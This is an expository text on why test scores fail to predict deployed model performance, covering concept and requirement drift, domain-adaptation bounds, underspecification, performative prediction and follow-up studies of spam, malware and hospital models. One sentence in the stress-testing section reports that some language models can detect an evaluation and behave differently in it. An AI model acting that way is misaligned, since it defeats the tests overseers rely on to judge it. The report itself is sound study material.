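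The argument for calling this concept drift is that P(y|x) has changed. For a patient with a reading of 135/85, the probability that "hypertension" is the correct answer was 0 under the old guideline and is 1 under the new one, while the mix of patients is the same. There is also a precedent in the survey by Gama and colleagues, which gives the example of a reader of property news who loses interest in houses after buying one. The survey classes this as real concept drift, although the only change is in what one person wants.

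The objection is that y now stands for something else. Let y₁ be the old label and y₂ the new one. Each has the same relation to the readings before and after the guideline:

P_after(y₁|x) = P_before(y₁|x) and P_after(y₂|x) = P_before(y₂|x).

P(y|x) seems to change only because doctors began asking for y₂ instead of y₁. A blood pressure reading of 135/85 carried the same stroke risk the day after the announcement as the day before.

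Andrew Ng, the founder of the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, separates concept drift from changing requirements for a similar reason. His letter *Developing AI Products Part 5* gives the example of a model that predicts house prices from floor area and loses accuracy as inflation pushes prices up, which he calls concept drift. His example of "changing requirements" is a system that detects construction workers who enter a dangerous area without a hard hat. It used to flag them after 5 seconds, but new safety rules require it to do so after 3. Ng grants that such a change sometimes shows up as concept drift, but he treats it separately because it often comes from a change in the product's specification rather than in the world.

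Both positions are consistent, and the formal definition cannot decide between them because it depends on already knowing what y is. Separate names are still useful in practice because the two kinds of change require different repairs to the test set. When spammers change their habits, the labels on last year's messages remain correct, but that kind of mail no longer arrives, so the provider has to collect new messages. When a guideline changes, a patient from 2015 gets a new label but may still be typical of today's patients, so the hospital can keep its test patients and correct their labels. The property reader's case falls in between, because his old labels correctly record what he wanted last year but are wrong as a guide to what he wants now.

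How developers repair the model also depends on how they built the requirement into it. If one component of Ng's system detects bare heads and a separate timer counts the seconds, an engineer can change the timer's limit from 5 seconds to 3. If a single neural network learned the whole task from video clips labelled under the old rule, every clip of a worker who stayed bareheaded for between 3 and 5 seconds now has the wrong label, and the developers have to correct those labels before they retrain the network.

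### Relabelling the test set

The work therefore starts with the test labels, because without correct ones nobody can measure how much worse the model performs or whether a new version is better. If the hospital stored the readings, a short program can apply the new limit to all 1,000 patients. If it stored only "hypertension" or "no hypertension", it cannot tell the 140 patients between the limits from the 560 below them. The new sepsis label needs results from laboratory tests that doctors may never have ordered for some patients, and the team has to remove those patients from the test set or keep an uncertain label for them. Ng asks whether a team could find the documentation and the exact version of the data that a colleague labelled two years earlier, and he describes the tools for managing data as much less mature than those for managing code.

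Where people have to judge each case again, as with social media posts, they can start with a sample. Suppose 1,000 stored posts have the same counts as the patients, with 300 prohibited under the old rule and another 140 under the new one. If moderators relabel 200 posts chosen at random and find the old model right on 86% of them, the margin of error is 4.8 points, too wide to rule out an accuracy of 90%. Because this new rule only adds to what is prohibited, the 300 posts keep their labels, and the moderators can instead choose all 200 from the other 700. The margin then shrinks to about 3.9 points, and the top of the interval falls just below 90%. This shortcut does not work for a redefinition like that of sepsis, which moves cases in both directions.

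Dussa-Zieger and colleagues list several ways to check whether labels are correct, but some of them fail when a requirement changes. Two of the methods flag labels that a trained model fails to reproduce or predicts with little confidence. The old hypertension model reproduces all 140 outdated labels, so neither method would flag them. Dussa-Zieger and colleagues also advise concentrating expert review on cases near the boundary between two answers. That would work better here, because all 140 cases are near the boundary.

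They also recommend having several people label the same cases and measuring their agreement, for instance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose one doctor applies the old limit and another the new one. They agree on 86% of the patients. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.44 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 52.4%, so kappa is

(0.86 − 0.524)/(1 − 0.524) ≈ 0.71.

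This counts as "substantial" agreement under a common rule of thumb, and a hospital that looked only at the figure might not notice that its doctors were following different guidelines. It would be obvious from the disagreements, because they all concern patients between the two limits.

The old labels are worth keeping next to the new ones, with a note of the rule used for each set. If the model's accuracy on this year's patients is 82% by the new limit and 96% by the old one, the hospital can see that the model has also become less accurate at its original task.

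### Criteria that change during grading

The hypertension limit changed in writing on a known date. People's standards can also change while they look at a model's output, without anyone issuing a new rule. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this among developers grading a large language model's output and called it "criteria drift".

The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks. A language model suggests criteria in plain words and turns each into several candidate checks, some in program code and some as instructions for another language model to judge the outputs. Meanwhile the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks. To see how people would use it, the researchers recruited nine practitioners through Twitter, all of whom had built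 products with language models. The task was to check the results of a program that used GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each. Participants could change the task, and one did. They had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud as they worked.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not expected, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require this only of most entities. The same output, with two proper nouns among its three entities, would then change from bad to good. Another participant became unsure whether the program should list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike,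 and remarked that "it's hard to know until you see it". Some went back and changed earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with previous grades.

Shankar and colleagues conclude that people cannot completely determine the criteria before judging some outputs. That is a strong claim to rest on nine experienced volunteers, almost all working on the same small task. The researchers acknowledge that the sessions were too short for many rounds of revision and did not cover a system in use. They doubt that the criteria would have settled after an hour or two of grading, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs in front of them and a new model would produce different outputs. They compare this to courts, which never finish working out a standard as new cases come in. The argument is reasonable, but they did not test it by having anyone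 grade for longer.

Even the modest finding that experienced people revise their standards within 40 minutes matters for testing before deployment. If a developer becomes more lenient halfway through grading 100 outputs, the score mixes two standards, and a later change in the score may come from the grader instead of the model. Shankar and colleagues note that teachers often adjust their marking scheme as they discover common errors, then regrade the work they have already marked. A developer can do the same by grading a first batch to work out the criteria, writing them down, and then regrading the whole batch.

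## Why a good test score can fail to predict performance in use

The argument that even a careful test can mislead has three premises:

1. A test measures how often a model errs on cases from one period, with the labels and the surrounding software of that period.
2. How often the model errs in use depends on the cases, the standard for a correct answer and the software at the time of use.
3. All of these can change after the test without leaving any trace in the test data.

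The same test result is therefore compatible with very different error rates in use. This does not establish that performance will fall, or by how much. The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third matters more in some settings than others, since a model that reads printed postcodes may face nearly the same task for years.

### Five sources of the gap

Suppose an email provider has a full-scale spam filter, with many more inputs than the link filter, and measures an error rate of 7% on 2,000 test messages. Its true error on all the mail from that period is 7.5%. On the first day of use the error is 9%, and a year later it is 14%. The provider then adopts a broader definition of spam, under which the error on the same mail is 18%. The gap between the error in use and the measured error is the sum of four differences:

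18 − 7 = (7.5 − 7) + (9 − 7.5) + (14 − 9) + (18 − 14) = 0.5 + 1.5 + 5 + 4 = 11 points.

| Difference | Points | How the provider could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and selection error | 0.5 | Label many more messages from the test period |
| Mismatch at launch | 1.5 | Label mail from the first days of use |
| Drift since launch | 5 | Label current mail by the old definition |
| Requirement change | 4 | Label the same mail again by the new definition |

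The equation holds for any numbers because the intermediate terms cancel. Separating the differences is useful because they need different remedies, and because the confidence interval around the test score covers only the part of the first difference that is due to chance. Some of the differences can be negative and offset others, so a total of zero does not prove that nothing has changed.

The share of the gap attributed to drift depends partly on the order of the steps. If the new definition would have added 2 points to the error at launch, a provider that made this comparison first would attribute 2 points to the requirement change and 7 to drift, and the total would still be 11.

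Selection error arises when the provider picks the candidate with the best test score. If 20 candidates all had a true error of 7.5% and made their mistakes independently, the luckiest would on average have a test error of about 6.4% on 2,000 messages. Real candidates tend to fail on the same messages, which makes the gap between test error and true error smaller.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to separate selection from mismatch in image recognition. Researchers had compared models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures, for about a decade, so years of tuning might have fitted the models to those test images. Recht and colleagues gathered new test images from the same sources and repeated the original labelling procedures. Accuracy on the new images was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10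 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

Chance could not explain this, because with 10,000 new ImageNet images the margin of error was at most one point. If tuning had been the cause, the later models should have lost the most, but they generally lost less than the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they could almost recover the original ImageNet scores by using only the easiest of their candidate images. The new images came from a similar period to the old ones, so scores on two test sets that were meant to be alike differed by more than ten points even without drift.

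The four differences leave out changes in the software around the model. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, points out that a deployed system has many components besides the model, including servers, tools and additional classifiers. Workshop participants said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. If a new version of the component that extracts text from attachments raised the filter's error from 18% to 20%, that would add a fifth difference of 2 points. The provider can measure this difference directly by running both versions on the same messages.

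### A limit on the error after a change

Learning theory offers an upper limit on a model's error after the data change. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove it for a model that learns from one population and then has to work on another. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the mail of existing users and applied to a new user's mail. The two populations can equally be last year's mail and this year's. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, the bound is

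new error ≤ old error + distance between the inputs + λ.

The distance is based on how often two models disagree on the old inputs and how often they disagree on the new ones. It is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of models the learning algorithm could have produced. Estimating it requires inputs from both periods but no labels. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of error on the old data and error on the new data for any single one of these models.

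The link filter's algorithm can choose among four rules: flag messages with links, flag messages without links, flag everything or flag nothing. Any two of these rules disagree on the messages with links, on those without, or on all of them, so the distance is the change in the share of messages with links. When spammers moved to plain text in the earlier example, that share stayed at 40% and the distance was zero, but the filter's error rose from 7% to 31%. Flagging messages with links was the best of the four rules in both periods, so λ is 7% + 31% = 38%, and the bound is 7% + 0 + 38% = 45%. The bound holds only because λ includes the higher error rate. Without new labels, a provider could estimate only the first two terms, which add up to 7%.

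λ contains concept drift, but other things too. When links merely spread to 60% of messages, P(y|x) stayed the same, yet λ is 7% + 8% = 15% because the filter's ordinary mistakes count in both periods. The bound is then 7% + 20% + 15% = 42%, although the true error is 8%. λ can also be large without concept drift if no available model suits both periods, as with the straight-line models in the example by Hinder and colleagues.

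Another theorem in the same paper isolates concept drift more clearly by replacing λ with the average difference between the old and new P(y|x). For the spam that moved to plain text, this difference is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.24. Adding it to the old error gives 31%, exactly the filter's new error. Tian (2024) calls the corresponding term of a related bound "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides. Ben-David and colleagues expect this difference to be small in practice. That is reasonable when the old and new data come from two users who broadly agree on what spam is, but much less so when they come from different years and spammers have changed their methods in between. In both theorems, calculating the term that contains concept drift requires correct answers for the new data.

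No test on past data alone can guarantee future performance. In the year after the test, the mail might stay the same, or spammers might move to plain text. The test data and the share of new messages with links would be the same in both cases, so any method that uses only this information must give the same forecast. But the filter's error would be 7% in the first case and 31% in the second. A guarantee needs either an assumption about how the correct answers will change or correct answers for new messages.

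A good test score may not predict performance in use even if P(y|x) stays the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Each available model cuts the line in one place and answers "yes" to the left of the cut and "no" to the right. The old data consist of every second point, for which the correct answer is always "no", and the new data consist of the points in between, for which it is always "yes". No point has changed its label, and the distance between the two sets of inputs is tiny, but the best model for the old data gets nearly all the new data wrong.

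The example is artificial, but it shows why unchanged labels help so little when the model has never seen the new inputs. A filter that reads whole messages is usually in this situation, since it rarely receives the same message twice.

### Equal scores, different models

The same training procedure can often produce many models with nearly the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call such a procedure underspecified in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). The models may behave very differently when conditions change, and which one the developer gets can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training.

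D'Amour and colleagues use a standard epidemic model as one illustration. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the number of days that person remains infectious. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. This is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.4 and D = 5, so a researcher cannot tell the two versions apart by testing them on data from the first weeks. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected in the first version and about 15% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts that fit the early data identically but have peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

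The researchers also tested a neural network that predicts, every six hours, whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury in the next 48 hours. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They trained 15 models, using three variants of the network and five random seeds for each. On ordinary test data, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines recall and precision.

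Doctors diagnose kidney injury from creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a broad set of tests, while those who need closer attention may also have it measured at other times with a smaller set. The time of day and the choice of tests are therefore related to a patient's risk, but they depend largely on hospital routine. To test how much the models relied on that routine, the researchers shifted the times in the test records. In a second version, they also removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more between models, especially in the second version. Two models that differed only in their random seed also changed their decisions in response to these shifts, but for mostly different patients and times.

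Because the changes were artificial, the experiment does not show how much accuracy a model would lose in a real hospital. The researchers also acknowledge that kidney function varies over the day and that the other blood tests carry medical information. But a hospital that moved its ward rounds would change its records in a similar way, and the ordinary test gives no reason to choose a model that relies less on the time of day. Such a model may do equally well on that test, as one trained without the time stamps did in a preliminary check.

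Underspecification means that the same event may add two points of drift for one model and eight for another with an identical test score. It is not a separate term in the sum of differences.

### Models that change their own data

In these examples, the mail and the patients changed for reasons unconnected with the model, but a model can also cause the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcome they are supposed to predict. In the paper's lending example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

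They write θ for the settings of a model and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using it. An ordinary test measures a model's loss, a numerical penalty for errors, on a distribution that existed before deployment. The performative risk is its average loss on D(θ), the cases that it brings about. This leads to two ways in which a model can be the best:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, when each is judged on the cases that it would itself bring about.
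- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the cases that this one brings about. Retraining it on those cases produces the same model again.

Suppose 6% of a group of borrowers default when the bank charges everyone its basic rate. The bank then charges more for higher predicted risk, and each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.4 percentage points to the actual default rate. The loss is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment.

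| | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on past loans | 6% | 6% | 0.056 |
| First use | 6% | 8.4% | 0.078 |
| Stable model | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Optimal model | 0% | 6% | 0.060 |

The model looks right on past loans but underestimates defaults as soon as the bank uses it. Retraining raises the prediction to 8.4%, which raises interest rates and pushes actual defaults to about 9.4%. With repeated retraining, both figures reach 10%. The forecast is then correct and further retraining changes nothing, but more borrowers default than before and the loss is higher than at first use. The model with the lowest performative risk predicts no defaults. It is wrong about the 6% of borrowers who default, but it keeps interest rates low. A bank would probably not want to set its rates this way, so it still needs to decide what the predictions are for.

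Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. If each percentage point in the predicted default rate added more than one point to the actual rate, the bank's forecasts would climb until they reached 100%. Under similar conditions the stable and optimal models are also close together, but not in general. A follow-up paper, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), describes a case in which retraining converges on the model with the highest performative risk. Finding the optimum is harder than finding a stable model because, as *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) explains, it requires comparison with the data that other models would have produced, which records of past loans do not contain.

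Sometimes people predict an outcome in order to prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of a medical condition. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would develop kidney injury without treatment. If early treatment prevents half of these cases, only 30 of the flagged patients develop it, and the precision seems to fall from 60% to 30% even though the model has worked as intended.

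#### Opponents who adapt

Spammers and fraudsters deliberately adapt to a model. The more spam the link filter catches, the more spammers gain by leaving out links, so high recall in the test is a reason to expect drift. Perdomo and colleagues treat this strategic behaviour as a special case of performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the idea to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input as little as possible to change the model's answer.

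The theory of performative prediction fits some opponents better than others. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it assumes that the data respond smoothly to the model, whereas other models of strategic behaviour start from what people want. Spammers may not respond smoothly. If slightly tightening a filter blocks a whole mailing, the sender may rewrite everything. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, but when a provider restores an old filter, a spammer can reuse a trick learned earlier.

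Opponents can also look for the change that does the most damage to a particular model. In a theoretical analysis, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift designed to harm one model roughly tripled its error but had very little effect on another model with the same test performance.

### Anticipating changes with stress tests

Developers can test for foreseeable changes before release. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. A stratified evaluation reports performance separately for different groups of cases. A shifted evaluation uses data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, such as images from a different camera or data from a later period. A contrastive evaluation alters individual inputs and checks whether the model's answers change when they should not.

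A stratified evaluation of the link filter finds that it errs on 10% of messages with links and 5% of those without. As long as P(y|x) stays the same, its error must lie between 5% and 10% for any mix of the two, so the provider can rule out large losses from data drift alone. A contrastive evaluation would remove the link from each spam message and find that the filter never flags the result. This would expose its weakness against plain-text spam before any spammer exploits it.

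The evaluation cannot show whether or when spammers will make this change, or how many will. The provider can calculate the error for any assumed move to plain text, but the assumed percentages are guesses. Stress tests also cover only the changes somebody has thought of. Passing one stress test gives limited assurance about other changes, because D'Amour and colleagues often found little correlation between a model's results on different stress tests. Some language models can also detect an evaluation and may behave differently in it, as Rao and colleagues mention.

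### How far old scores predict new ones

The argument so far concerns what can happen, and the bounds allow for very bad outcomes. In experiments with many models, the relation between old and new scores has often been remarkably regular. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that the new accuracy was close to

1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model that scores 80% on the original images would be expected to score about 69% on the new ones, and a model that scores 75% about 63%. The better model stays ahead, and its lead grows from 5 percentage points to about 6.

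In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a wider range of tasks, with more than 3,000 trained models. The task closest to drift was classifying satellite images. The researchers trained models on images from 2002 to 2013, tested them on images from 2016 to 2018 and scored each model by its accuracy in its worst region of the world. Across 162 models, a straight line accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the new scores, after a standard rescaling of the percentages. For CIFAR-10 and a new version of its test set, the figure was 99.7% across 1,060 models. The bounds of Ben-David and colleagues can guarantee similar scores when the data are similar, but they do not explain how new scores can be very different from the old ones and still be predictable from them.

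This is good evidence that test scores still have some value once the data change. But the scores alone cannot predict future accuracy, because the slope and position of the line depend on the change. Researchers found each line by testing many models on new data with correct answers, which a provider does not have before launch. Two image classifiers with test accuracies of 80% and 75% would both meet a requirement of 70%, but according to the ImageNet line, both would fall below 70% on the new images.

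The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in tissue images, using images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95% on images from the new one. For CIFAR-10 images with a simple kind of random noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation. In their theoretical model, the pattern can also fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the change.

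Small differences in test scores are a poor guide to differences on new data, even where the overall trend is strong. Two of the best ImageNet models in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 82.9% and 82.5% on the original images, and both scored 72.2% on the new ones. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 points on ImageNet but 2.4 points on heavily pixelated images, and the ImageNet scores did not reliably predict which models would do better on the pixelated images. They also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genetic data, all with similar performance on British participants. The rank correlation between performance on British participants and performance on others was only 0.135, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. These findings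 are compatible with those of Miller and colleagues, because a line through models with accuracies from 60% to 95% can fit very well and still be little help in predicting which of two models at 93% will do better on new data.

Most of this evidence also comes from images whose correct labels do not change, as a photograph of a cat is still labelled "cat" in different lighting. Concept drift can reverse a ranking. Once spam falls to 45% of messages with links, the link filter does worse than one that flags nothing. A change in requirements can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the two hypertension models.

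The ranking of models by test score is therefore more likely to hold in use than the scores themselves, provided that the differences between the models are large and the correct answers have stayed much the same. A provider has reason to prefer a filter that scored 93% to one that scored 80%. But to find out whether the chosen filter still meets a requirement of 90% a year later, the provider needs to check it against correct answers for that year's mail.

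## How much performance deployed models have lost

Researchers measure this loss by leaving a model unchanged and scoring it on later cases once the correct answers are known. Recent long follow-ups give very different results. A model that predicts which children an emergency department will admit became clearly worse between 2019 and 2024. A similar model for emergency patients ranked them slightly better over six later years than in the years its training data came from. The best-known experiment on the subject found degradation in 91% of cases, but that result applies more narrowly than it seems to.

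### The 91% figure

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, paired four common kinds of model (linear regression, random forest, boosted ensemble of decision trees and neural network) with each of 32 datasets, for 128 pairs. All the models predicted numbers: flight delays at 15 US airports, the next day's closing price of 11 stocks, delays to patients' examinations at four outpatient facilities, and the next day's temperature and humidity in Basel.

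For each pair the researchers ran 20,000 trials. Each trial picked a random deployment date, trained the model on the year before it and tested the model again after a random interval. They then calculated

relative error = MSE at the later date / MSE at the time of training,

where MSE, the mean squared error, is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. A relative error of 2 means that the typical error has grown by a factor of √2, or about 41%. If a model at first explained 80% of the variation in the outcome, a doubled MSE would reduce this to 60%, provided that the outcomes still varied as much as before.

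Vela and colleagues do not state how large or how lasting a rise in error had to be to count towards the 91%. Elsewhere they call a model accurate while its relative error is below 2, but they do not say whether they used this limit for the count. The pairs are also less varied than their number suggests. Airports and stocks make up 26 of the 32 datasets, and one storm or one fall in the market affects many of them at once. Some models are also poorly suited to predicting stock prices. A random forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a price higher than any it has seen. The experiment included no classifiers. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review for hospital laboratories, rightly warns readers that the 91% does not estimate how many of their tools will degrade.

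The researchers left out datasets with gaps or abrupt changes, so a few crises cannot explain the result.

The individual curves are more informative than the total. On one dataset, the neural network was accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, while the linear regression stayed accurate throughout. Other models' errors rose and fell with the seasons, so a test six months after training would have given a worse result than one after twelve.

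An unchanged model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and answers does, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that degradation is a phenomenon of its own, which drift can trigger but not entirely explain. Choosing deployment dates at random doesn't remove drift, because every test still comes later than its training data. But their experiment shows that the same drift can ruin one model and hardly affect another, much as D'Amour and colleagues found for models with equal test scores.

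### Random and time-ordered tests

*Wild-Time* (Yao et al., 2022) compared classifiers' scores on data from the training period with their scores on later data, using six tasks in areas such as news, healthcare and facial recognition. Scores were much lower on the later data for every task. The paper also tested 13 training methods, and none was consistently more robust than standard training.

Such a gap appears only if the test data are later than the training data. Research on Android malware shows how much can depend on this. Published detectors had reached F1 scores of up to 0.99, where F1 combines precision and recall:

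F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argue that two kinds of bias commonly inflate these scores. One concerns time. If researchers split several years of apps at random, a detector may be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014. Malware often comes in families that share code, so the training set probably contains relatives of the malware in the test set, including some written later, which a detector in real use couldn't have learned from.

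The other bias comes from the mix of malware and harmless apps in the test set. Suppose a detector finds 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If half of the apps are malware, its precision is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.01) = 98% and its F1 is 0.94. If only one app in ten is malware, the same detector's precision drops to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.018) = 83% and its F1 to 0.87.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed rules for realistic tests and applied them to three published detectors, using 129,000 apps spanning more than three years. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), bias in time and in the mix of cases still invalidates a large fraction of published detection results.

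That review also notes that random and time-ordered splits measure different things. Only a time-ordered split estimates performance after the training period. Both scores can be correct, and the difference between them is roughly the effect of drift since training. That estimate covers only one past period, and drift may be weaker or stronger in the next.

*LAMDA* (2025) reports results for malware detectors trained on Android apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested on apps from as late as 2025. Their performance dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017. On API Graph, another collection of Android apps, scores changed only modestly from year to year. New malware families are one likely cause of such drops. *DRIFT* (2026) covers the domain names that malware generates to contact its operators, and its dataset grew from 58 malware families in 2017 to 71 by 2020.

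Researchers cannot measure drift in many datasets because nobody recorded when the cases arose. *TabReD* (Rubachev and colleagues, 2024) examined the datasets used to compare models on tables of data, such as customer or sales records. It found 53 that might contain drift, but only 15 had timestamps that would allow a time-ordered split.

### A risk score for US veterans

Hospitals keep dated records for years, so much of the evidence about deployed models comes from medicine. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The VA trained the model on 2016 records and began using it in January 2019. The researchers applied the unchanged model to about 5.5 million patients in December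 of each year from 2016 to 2020, and checked the outcomes the following March.

The main analysis treats the 10% of patients with the highest scores as high risk. Precision in this group, the share who went to hospital or died, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Recall stayed at about 48%, and accuracy was 89.9% at both the start and the end of the period. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) was also stable. This is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

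How can precision fall by more than a fifth while the model ranks patients as well as before? The score is a percentile, so the model always flags 10% of patients, however many are going to fall ill. The share of all patients who went to hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. If the model had found exactly the same proportion of them as in 2016, precision would still have dropped to

0.484 × 2.97/10 = 14.4%.

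The lower number of events therefore accounts for nearly all of the loss. This looks like label shift, although 19 of the model's inputs also changed markedly, including outpatient visits and telehealth use. The researchers did not measure whether the relationship between inputs and outcomes had changed.

The drift led the model to wrongly flag an estimated 18,288 more patients. The VA also tracks how many high-risk patients receive a palliative care visit. Among patients who received one, the share whom the model had wrongly flagged rose from 61% in 2018 to 69% in 2020.

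Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, and they link the pronounced changes to the COVID-19 pandemic. The yearly figures complicate this account:

| Month of the score | Patients with the outcome | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 3.76% | 18.2% |
| December 2017 | 3.88% | 18.7% |
| December 2018 | 3.89% | 18.4% |
| December 2019 | 3.13% | 15.7% |
| December 2020 | 2.97% | 14.2% |

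The largest fall came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, mostly before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. The study compares 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, but not 2018 with 2019. The pandemic may explain the last fall in the table, but something else probably contributed to the larger one before it.

### Ranking patients and counting beds

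A hospital can also use a model's probabilities to forecast how many beds it will need. Suppose the predicted risks of 100 emergency patients add up to 30 admissions. If doctors start admitting 40 out of 100 such patients, and every patient's chance rises in proportion, the model still ranks the patients as well as before, but the forecast is ten beds short. The AUC can't reveal this error because it measures only ranking, so the hospital also has to check calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

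*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports that, without retraining, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while its daily error in the predicted number of beds rose from 2.7 to 10.6. After 2022, the model increasingly underestimated admissions among the children it rated as high risk.

The other emergency model kept its ability to rank patients. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* reports an AUC of 0.860 on the training data from 2016 and 2017, and an average of 0.875 over the following six years. But the error in its daily bed forecast rose from 0.04 to 7.4, and performance was worst during the pandemic, between 2020 and 2022. The increase exaggerates the damage because the 0.04 was measured on the training data, where many methods make a model's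 predicted total nearly match the actual total. The error on data not used in training would have been a fairer baseline.

### Old models and harder cases

A falling score may mean a model is out of date, or that the later cases are harder for any model, as with the spam filter's newsletters. In both emergency studies, the researchers also retrained a copy of the model at regular intervals, which helps tell these explanations apart. A study of fraud detection, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), made a similar comparison over four successive periods.

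| Model | Measure | Original score | Later score, not retrained | Later score, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's emergency admissions | AUC | 0.852 | 0.799 | 0.838 |
| Emergency admissions | AUC | 0.860 | 0.875 | 0.893 |
| Fraud detection | F1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The children's model lost 0.053. A retrained copy was 0.039 better in 2024, so about three quarters of the loss came from not retraining the model. The other emergency model seems to have lost nothing, but it was also out of date. Later patients were easier to rank, and a model trained on newer data would have ranked them better.

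In fraud detection, by contrast, most of the decline would have happened even with retraining. The detector flags transactions that look unusual, and its F1 was low from the start. F1 fell by about a quarter, but even the best retrained version reached only 0.22 in the last period. The steepest drop came between the second period and the third, when fraud also became rarer, falling from 3.49% of cases to 3.13%. That change alone would lower F1 by about a tenth at most.

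Another way to isolate the effect of a model's age is to keep the test year fixed and vary the training year. For *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay*, researchers in Hong Kong trained ten models to predict deaths in intensive care, each on a single year of data from 2008 to 2017, and tested them all on patients from 2018. The 2008 model had the lowest AUC, 0.852, compared with 0.878 for the 2017 model. Using data nine years older therefore lowered the AUC by less than 0.03. The 2013 model had the highest AUC, 0.881, so newer data were not always better.

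Other follow-ups fall between these results:

- Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients of 2008–2010 and used it on patients of 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, it missed one more case of sepsis and wrongly flagged seven more people.
- Models of heart disease and stroke risk in *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* declined steadily as patients became more distant from the reference years 1999–2000. Traditional statistical formulas and machine-learning models did about equally well on the later patients.
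- A model that predicts death after surgery, described in *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, lost a statistically significant but modest amount of AUC in live use. Part of the reason may be that its new patients differed from the original group.
- An online therapy service had one model for patients who complete their treatment and another for those who drop out early. As *Predicting completion and early dropout in routine-care internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy* reports, the first kept its modest ability to rank patients in later years, while the second became weaker.

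Overall scores may also hide changes for particular groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, researchers followed models of surgical complications at VA hospitals from 2014 to 2023, over 1.7 million operations. Gaps in performance between patients of different races and sexes changed over time, and updating the models narrowed some gaps and widened others.

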